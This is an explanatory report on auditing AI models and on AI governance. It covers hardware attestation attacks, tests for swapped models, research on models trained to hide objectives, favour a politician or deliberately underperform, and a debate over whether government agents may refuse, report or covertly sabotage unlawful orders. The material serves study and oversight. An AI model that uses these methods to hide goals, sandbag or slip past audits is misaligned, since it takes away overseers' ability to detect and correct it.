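A company that wants to keep its weights secret could log only their measurement. Users would then know that the weights had not changed since an auditor examined them, but this assurance is useful only if the audit was good.

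### Who holds the keys

The user must also trust whoever certifies the hardware. The security company Trail of Bits argued in *PCC* (2024) that attestation gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys. A government that could force Apple to certify a tampered server could defeat the check, although Apple's engineers would have to cooperate and keep quiet.

In 2026 Apple extended the system to Google's data centres and Nvidia's chips (Apple, *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*). InfoQ (2026) reports that any component able to leak users' data there must pass checks that rely on at least two independent vendors. Compromising Intel, Nvidia or Google alone is therefore not enough to leak the data. This protects users well against one dishonest company, but less well against the United States government, which has power over all three and over Apple.

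Someone with physical access to a server can also attack the hardware. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses a cheap device attached to a server's memory to extract the keys that sign attestations on recent Intel and AMD processors. A machine with a stolen key can pass for a protected one. The danger is greatest when the user distrusts the operator, who has physical access to the servers. Apple tries to prevent such tampering by photographing each server's components at high resolution before sealing the server, and an outside observer monitors the process.

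In 2024 tests of Nvidia's H100 chips, protected processing slowed typical language-model requests by less than 7% and hardly slowed the largest models at all. Most of the delay came from encrypting data on its way to and from the chip.

### Detecting a swapped model from its answers

Without attestation, outsiders can only study the chatbot's answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes hosts that advertise one model and run another, perhaps a cheaper or more compressed one. A dishonest host can also recognise common test questions and send only those to the advertised model.

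*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a check that uses ordinary-looking questions. The auditor runs a trusted copy of the model, collects many answers to each question and scores them. The auditor then ranks the hosted service's answer among them by score. If the service runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank. If the ranks bunch together over many questions, the models probably differ.

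A host can make this harder by swapping the model only some of the time. If it does so for a share q of requests, the chance of any given answer becomes

P(answer) = (1 − q) × P_real(answer) + q × P_other(answer)

The smaller q is, the more requests the auditor needs, because the service behaves more like an honest one. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) detected a 10% swap with a few hundred requests, at a cost of cents. Their test also stayed within its false-alarm limit on all 26 honest services they tried, even though such services can run the same model in slightly different ways.

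These tests require a trusted copy of the model, so they work for open-weight models but not for ChatGPT or Claude. An outsider can compare a closed model's current answers with ones saved earlier, but an ordinary update would also change the model's answers.

These tests are also better at catching a host that saves money than one that censors. Suppose a host diverts only questions about one political leader, and these make up one in 10,000 requests. A test with 300 typical questions has about a 3% chance of including one. But an auditor who already suspects the host can ask about the leader directly.

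### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor who examines the right model may still miss an objective the model was trained to conceal. Researchers study this by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind test with four teams. The company had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to behave in ways it had learned would score highly with reward models, the programs that rate answers during training. For example, its training documents falsely stated that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it put chocolate in sushi. Anthropic had also trained it not to admit why it did this. The three teams with access to the training data worked out the objective, while the fourth, which had no access, failed. One researcher on the fastest team needed only 90 minutes.

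The training data made this test easier than a real audit might be, because a small part of it explained every odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an attempt to audit a model without such data. One copy of a model describes another copy's internal activity in words, and a third copy tries to reconstruct the activity from the description. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Using this tool without the training data, an automated auditor found the objective 12% to 15% of the time, compared with less than 3% with other tools. The descriptions are sometimes wrong, so Anthropic looks for other evidence before relying on them.

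*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to words before and after further training. In a similar test, the words that stood out included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that featured in another planted preference. An auditor needs both versions of the model to do this, and outsiders rarely have both.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, then trained it not to admit to the behaviour. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's interests in discussions of policy. An automated investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 35.5% of the time when the investigator only chatted with the model, and 58.0% of the time with the best extra tool, which had the model continue many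 pieces of unformatted text.

The average depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from documents describing it were easier to catch than models that learned it from example conversations. In the hardest group, success averaged 22.2% across the tools. Someone hiding a loyalty would presumably choose the method that is harder to detect. Allowing ten guesses is also generous, because a real auditor who made ten different accusations against a company would convince few people.

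### Making a model easier to question

Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, took 14 of these models, including the one that favoured Russia, and collected their answers to ordinary requests. They trained a fresh copy of the underlying model on each set of answers, and then asked the originals and the copies about themselves. The copies described the hidden behaviour far more often:

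| Instructions during questioning | Originals that admitted it | Copies that admitted it |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's name and maker | 4% | 16% |
| Encouragement to be honest | 7% | 40% |
| A direct question about hidden goals | 22% | 65% |

The figures for the copies come from the best of several versions saved during training, but the researchers checked that this did not explain the difference. Copies of a model with no planted behaviour rarely confessed to one. The copies seem to pick up the behaviour more readily than they pick up the training to conceal it.

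The method worked much less well when the copy started from a different base model, or when the original had received a stronger kind of training against confessing. It also used the model's probabilities for each word of an answer, which a hosted service may not supply. An outside auditor would therefore need the developer's help.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for a suspected behaviour in which researchers retrain a small share of a model's weights on blatant examples of it. A model that already has the behaviour learns it faster. The researchers divide the model's score after this limited training by its score after unrestricted training. Alibaba's Qwen3.6 sometimes produces false claims of having run computer code. Its ratio was 0.64 for that behaviour and 0 for two other behaviours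 it was not known to have.

The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from an unaltered one, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. The model that favoured Russia was not among the seven. To use the method, an auditor needs permission to retrain the model and a fair idea of what to look for. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

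### Finding a loyalty to a government

A secretly loyal model advances the interests of a particular person or organisation, possibly a state, without its users' knowledge. The loyalty may affect every conversation or only a few, and it is much harder to find when it affects only a few.

In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models of three sizes that were loyal to one politician. When a user held extreme views that would help this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently, in about 70% of conversations. Otherwise, they behaved normally. When the user's views favoured another politician, the models encouraged action at most once in 100 conversations.

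Five fixed methods of questioning found nothing when auditors knew only that a model might be secretly loyal to a politician, or when they also knew which kind of conversation would reveal it. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the best method succeeded in 17% of 30 answers. The models were small and the loyalty was unusually violent, so the exact figures may not apply to a leading chatbot that slightly favours a foreign ministry.

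Checking the training data worked better. Another model read 100 random samples from each set and rated how worrying they were. Five of the seven top-rated samples were planted when one-eighth of the data was planted, and one of three was when the share was about 3%. Even one planted sample would give an investigator a lead, but Lamerton and Roger warn that a careful attacker could write examples that look harmless. Prasanna and colleagues' results support the warning, since the copies still learned to describe the hidden behaviour about as well after the researchers removed every answer that visibly showed it.

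An auditor who suspects a government can test all of them, because the list is short. Lamerton and Roger suggest testing each possible beneficiary in each plausible situation, with perhaps 20 automated conversations for each combination. Testing the 193 members of the United Nations would take 3,860 conversations for one situation and 386,000 for a hundred. The auditor must also compare results across countries, since an unaltered model sometimes gives answers that look loyal. Changing only the names of countries, as Liu and colleagues did in their test of Chinese models, is an easy way to begin.

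An audit that finds no problem is weak evidence that none exists. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found that scores from a popular automated auditor depended heavily on the information it was given. In one case, the average score for cheating on coding tasks rose from 1.7 to 6.1 out of 10 when the auditor received records of the model's earlier behaviour and a summary of the test they came from. The summary alone produced most of the increase.

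The model may also recognise that it is being audited. Using a tool that reads Claude's internal activity, Anthropic found signs that Claude suspected it was being tested on 26% of the problems in a common coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere report that auditors could not reliably identify models that deliberately hid their abilities.

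The results suggest that auditors do better when they have the training data, the weights and earlier versions of the model. Companies rarely give all of that to outsiders, though a government might be able to demand it. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman see a conflict of interest in the United States, where the public bodies able to audit leading models all belong to the executive branch. Those bodies have good reason to look for loyalty to China or to a model's developer, but little reason to look for it to the president. The executive also awards contracts and export licences, so a company might slant its model to please officials without being asked.

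One proposal is to create a technical team that answers to Congress and can test the models the government uses. The team would still be part of the state, but members of rival parties would receive its findings. Until it exists, the proposal is for independent researchers to test the public versions of the same models. They would usually have only a chat window and could not be sure that officials were using the same version.

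## Proposals to let governments block dangerous training

An auditor who finds a dangerous ability or a hidden loyalty in a model usually can't stop the company from using it. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed giving the American government that power, even over models a company never releases. At the time, Anthropic was still fighting the government in court over the Pentagon's supply chain label.

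### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

1. A company would assess the risks whenever it began training a frontier model or started using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
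2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test each model for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of human control and other threats to national security. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with "roughly employee-like access".
4. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. One version is a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build its successors.
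5. The law would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The blocking power also covers training and internal use because a model can do harm before it is released. Thieves could steal its weights, or the company could lose control of it while using it for research.

The waiting period addresses a feedback loop in which AI already helps researchers build new models, so each improvement can speed up the next. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had become drastically faster since the summer and that work on preventing harm needed time to keep up. He recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, which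 Amodei said had helped its staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues. That number means little without information on how serious the issues were, but it suggests that the company had been moving faster than its security team.

Amodei opposes a complete pause. He thinks it would be infeasible, let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and delay great benefits. He also thinks self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger everyone. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people. The leading companies had signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) found no new law and no real enforcement by early December.

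### Evidence for outside testing

On the day Amodei published his essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind new encryption standards. VandeHei and Allen report that the attack would take an impractical amount of computing power but alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group.

The public learned of this because Anthropic chose to announce it. A law that covered only released models would not have required a test, even though the ability already existed inside the company. Outside evaluators can also measure how quickly a company is advancing. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic agreed in October to let METR, a non-profit, assess its models and safety practices, and in November METR found that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

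Both cases support mandatory testing, but they support a power to block training less directly. A company could respond to a dangerous discovery by strengthening its safeguards, limiting access or giving defenders a head start. A regulator would need to show that these measures were not enough.

### Objections to the plan

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage. VandeHei and Allen quote him arguing that the plan's requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He added that the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use.

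The argument about costs holds whatever Amodei's motives are. A $5 million audit would hardly affect Anthropic, but a company with sales of $10 million could not survive it. How much this matters depends on which models the law covers. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford an audit. But safety advocates also worry about small downloadable models, and extending the law to those would impose the costs Sacks describes.

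Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, makes a harsher version of the charge, that big business does not need to capture these rules because it created them. However, Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei wants federal law to be a floor, with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that obeying the new law should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company trying to use regulation to its own advantage would more likely ask for one weak national rule and immunity for anyone who followed it.

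*David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks had also argued in September that companies do not need the government's permission to slow down. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a single company can slow down without permission, but it does not address Amodei's point about the competitor that refuses to wait.

Other critics think the plan does too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait almost worthless. He imagines six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and some much higher level of capability. Six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for the law would add 360 to 540 days, a more serious delay as long as companies do not make up the time elsewhere.

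In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what "pacing" means or how a government would enforce it. He expects governments to attempt it anyway, and warns that they will adopt a flawed version if no one has prepared a better one. The United States had already tried a crude form of control when the paper appeared.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in the second week of June 2026, Fable to the public and the more powerful Mythos to a restricted group. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

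According to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), Anthropic said the order did not specify the national security concerns. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set by statute and "grounded in technical facts". Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order that let companies volunteer their strongest models for government vetting before release.

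*US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) reports that officials had found ways to bypass the models' safeguards. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities. By 26 June the government was letting some American companies use Mythos (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). It lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a Commerce Department review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

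The reported reason is a legitimate safety concern, and none of these accounts mentions a demand to change what Claude says about politics. But the administration had called Anthropic "woke" in February and was still defending lawsuits from the company in June. Without published reasons, outsiders could not tell whether another company with the same flaw would have received the same order. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report in which AI executives called this improvised control more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The executives had an obvious interest in saying so, but they were asking for formal rules rather than no rules.

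### How a safety power could change a model's answers

A power to stop a model for safety reasons gives officials leverage over everything else the company does. Amodei himself called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. Suppose a company expects a new model to earn $20 million a day. While the safety review is under way, an official mentions that the model's answers about the president seem unfair. The company thinks there is a one in ten chance that ignoring the remark will add 30 days to the review. Its expected loss is

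0.1 × 30 × $20 million = $60 million

Changing the answers would cost far less. The official need not make a threat, and the final approval would say nothing about the president.

Putting models beyond a government's reach removes its leverage over what they say, but also its means of stopping a dangerous one. If a freely downloadable model could break into well-defended networks, governments could warn potential victims and help repair their networks, but they could not recall the copies people had already downloaded. A training run spread across many owners and countries may also have no single person whom officials could order to stop it.

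The conflict is sharper for some kinds of control than for others. To stop a dangerous model, a government needs some authority over training runs, weights and release. It has much less need to control the system prompt or choose the examples of good answers used in post-training. A law could therefore let an agency decide whether a model may run, but not what it says about politics. Whether that separation would last in practice depends on the details of the law.

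### Keeping safety rules and viewpoint rules apart

A law that lets governments block training first needs written criteria, because a company can't challenge a decision that has no stated grounds. Amodei's list of biology, cybersecurity and loss of control is fairly precise, but it ends with other key national security risks, which a government could use to cover almost any subject. The D.C. Circuit's reading of the word "manipulate" in Anthropic's case shows how broadly a court can interpret a security law. A safer law would list specific dangers and let only the legislature add to them.

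Even precise criteria leave room for judgement. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) criticises proposals that would require a company to convince auditors that its model is safe. He argues that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements. He fears that commercial pressure would lead them to approve dangerous models. The same vagueness would also let a hostile official reject a safe one. Measured results, such as whether a model can break into a standard test network, leave less room for either.

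An independent agency would reduce the president's influence over these judgements. Its members could serve fixed terms, and the law could forbid the president to dismiss them without good cause. But such protection may not hold. The Federal Trade Commission Act allows a president to remove commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance, yet Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in March 2025. An agency also needs independence from the companies, which employ many of the people able to test their models.

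A requirement to publish reasons would have helped in June, because Anthropic could have disputed the findings or fixed the flaw, and the public could have compared its treatment with that of other companies. Some details would help attackers, so the agency might give the full reasons to the company and a court and publish only a summary. It should also publish the test results of every model it reviews, so that it would have to explain why it blocked one model but not another with the same score.

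Courts can examine those reasons, but they may be too slow. The June order lasted 18 days, while the first ruling on the merits of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon took more than five months. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security. A law could reduce both problems by making every block expire after, say, two weeks unless the agency persuaded a judge to extend it. The government would then have to justify the block, as it must justify restrictions on speech under the human rights test.

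A ban on considering political content would be a hard safeguard to write, because an agency looking for a model's secret loyalty to a foreign government has to ask it political questions. A sensible compromise would let a separate body ask such questions and publish its findings, while forbidding the licensing agency from making approval depend on a model's opinions.

The ban would also need to cover people outside the agency. A senator or White House adviser could call the company while its application was pending, as officials already do without any licensing power. The law could require the company and the agency to log every contact with officials during a review. Someone could still break that rule to hide the pressure, but would have to rely on everyone else involved to keep quiet.

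Together, these safeguards could probably prevent an agency from openly blocking a model for its politics. They would be less effective at stopping a company from changing its model's answers in advance to avoid trouble, because a court would have no decision to review. Outsiders could look for such changes by comparing the model's answers before and after each review.

### What existing laws allow

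The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, already regulate the most capable models. Both use the number of operations in training to decide which models to cover:

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers with revenue over $500 million |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a safety framework and risk assessments, report incidents |
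| Power to stop a model | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it from the EU market | None |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

These thresholds partly address Sacks's objection. By the usual rule of thumb, training the larger Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so even a national supercomputing project fell below the European threshold. Training Covenant-72B took about a twentieth of that threshold. But a fixed threshold becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as training methods improve, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations.

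Neither law goes as far as Amodei's plan. The European duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so the Commission has no clear power to halt a training run for internal use. SB 53 requires large developers to report on risks from internal use but relies on publicity and fines for enforcement.

They also define danger differently. SB 53 covers catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident, such as help with a biological weapon or an autonomous cyberattack. It excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form. An official would struggle to fit a chatbot's account of an election into that definition. The AI Act's "systemic risk" includes harm to "society as a whole", and its introductory text mentions the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content".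 A voluntary code of practice narrows this to four main risks, but one of them is harmful manipulation, which an unfriendly regulator could interpret to include persuasive political speech.

The bodies that enforce these laws are not independent agencies of the kind described above. The EU's AI Office is part of the Commission, though companies can challenge its decisions in court. California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, is an elected politician. Missouri's letter about Trump's ranking also came from a state attorney general, so the main safeguard against political enforcement of SB 53 is the law's narrow definition.

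### AI and seizures of power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group might be able to seize power without anyone else's consent if AI systems could do the work of soldiers, officials and technicians. Leaders who seize power have always needed these people, who can refuse orders. Safety reviews could either reduce or worsen the danger of such a coup.

They identify three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace people with AI systems built to be loyal to one leader. Someone could plant a secret loyalty in systems that the army or government later adopted. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI abilities such as planning military strategy or finding security flaws. Company executives could do any of this too, so keeping a model away from the state would not remove the risk.

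A blocking power could help because reviewers might find a hidden loyalty in a model before the army installed it. The power could also give the government exclusive access to strong models if it kept private companies from using them. In June, the administration decided which American companies could first use Mythos, one of the world's most capable models. This was far from a coup, and gradual release to trusted companies can be good security practice, but no statute set out how officials should choose.

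Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful capabilities among several institutions and avoiding a single centralised AI project unless other risks make it necessary. For Amodei's plan, this suggests giving evaluators' findings to Congress and the courts as well as the executive, and putting the government's own models through the same tests.

### When an official gives an unlawful order

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey a broad set of laws even when the people instructing them want otherwise. It calls an agent that would break the law for its user an "AI henchman". The proposal matters most for agents that work for governments, because those agents may replace employees who would have refused an illegal order.

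Suppose an official tells an agent to delete entries from an electoral roll's record of who has voted. The agent could obey, refuse openly, report the official, or pretend to obey while doing something else. Open refusal is the safest of these in most cases, because the official learns that the agent has declined and can correct a misunderstanding or look for another way. Secret sabotage would make every government user doubt whether the software worked, which was the fear behind the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. An agent that automatically reported officials to outsiders could accuse an innocent person, because it often sees only a few documents and someone may have given it forged ones.

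A model's refusal helps only if the official can't switch to a more obedient model. A legislature could deal with this by requiring every AI agent in certain government roles to follow the law, with independent tests to check that it does. This is nearly the opposite of a purchasing rule that forbids refusals based on a vendor's policy, but the two could coexist if the purchasing rule covered only lawful requests.

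The harder problem is deciding what the law requires. An order to falsify votes is plainly illegal, but the legality of many surveillance programmes and military operations is unclear until a court rules. The official may also have a memorandum from government lawyers approving the order. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved brutal interrogation methods in an opinion that the department withdrew two years later. An agent that accepted any such memorandum would provide little protection. If it instead trusted only its own reading of the law, it would act as a judge without hearing both sides.

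Under military law, soldiers generally have to obey orders but must refuse those that are clearly criminal. An agent could follow a rule partly modeled on this one and always treat a court's order as outranking an official's. In doubtful cases, it could proceed only after a named person accepted responsibility, and keep a record that a court or legislature could examine later. Some unlawful orders would remain in force for a while, as they do now.

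The proposal also depends on the laws being worth following. A law-following chatbot in Thailand might refuse to criticise the king, and one in China might decline to describe the Tiananmen killings. In such countries, a rule meant to protect citizens from officials could help officials silence them. Limiting the duty to serious crimes and basic constitutional rules would avoid some of this censorship, though governments can also write censorship into the criminal law.

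### Who has the right to decide

Every proposal to let a model refuse an official raises the question of who taught it to refuse. At present that is mostly a company whose executives voters did not choose. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responds to Amodei's September essay by arguing that people should take his warnings seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. In his newsletter article *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. He also objects to Amodei's comparison of outside evaluators to bank regulators, arguing that regulators' findings matter only because the government can impose serious penalties.

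This objection is persuasive on safety. A cyberattack or an epidemic would hurt people who never agreed to a company's terms of service, and an elected legislature has a better claim than the company to decide how much of that risk those people should bear. Amodei largely agrees, so he wants the government to have the final say over dangerous training.

This argument is much less persuasive for political speech. A government's right to decide comes from elections, and voters need information the government does not control to judge it. A majority can therefore legitimately vote for strict tests of cyber capabilities, but it would undermine its own authority if it let ministers decide what chatbots say about ministers. This does not give the company a right to impose its own politics, though its users can at least switch to a competitor.

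People abroad also have no say through elections. Someone in Nairobi who was using Fable 5 on 12 June lost access because of a decision by an American department and an American company, and had no vote in either.
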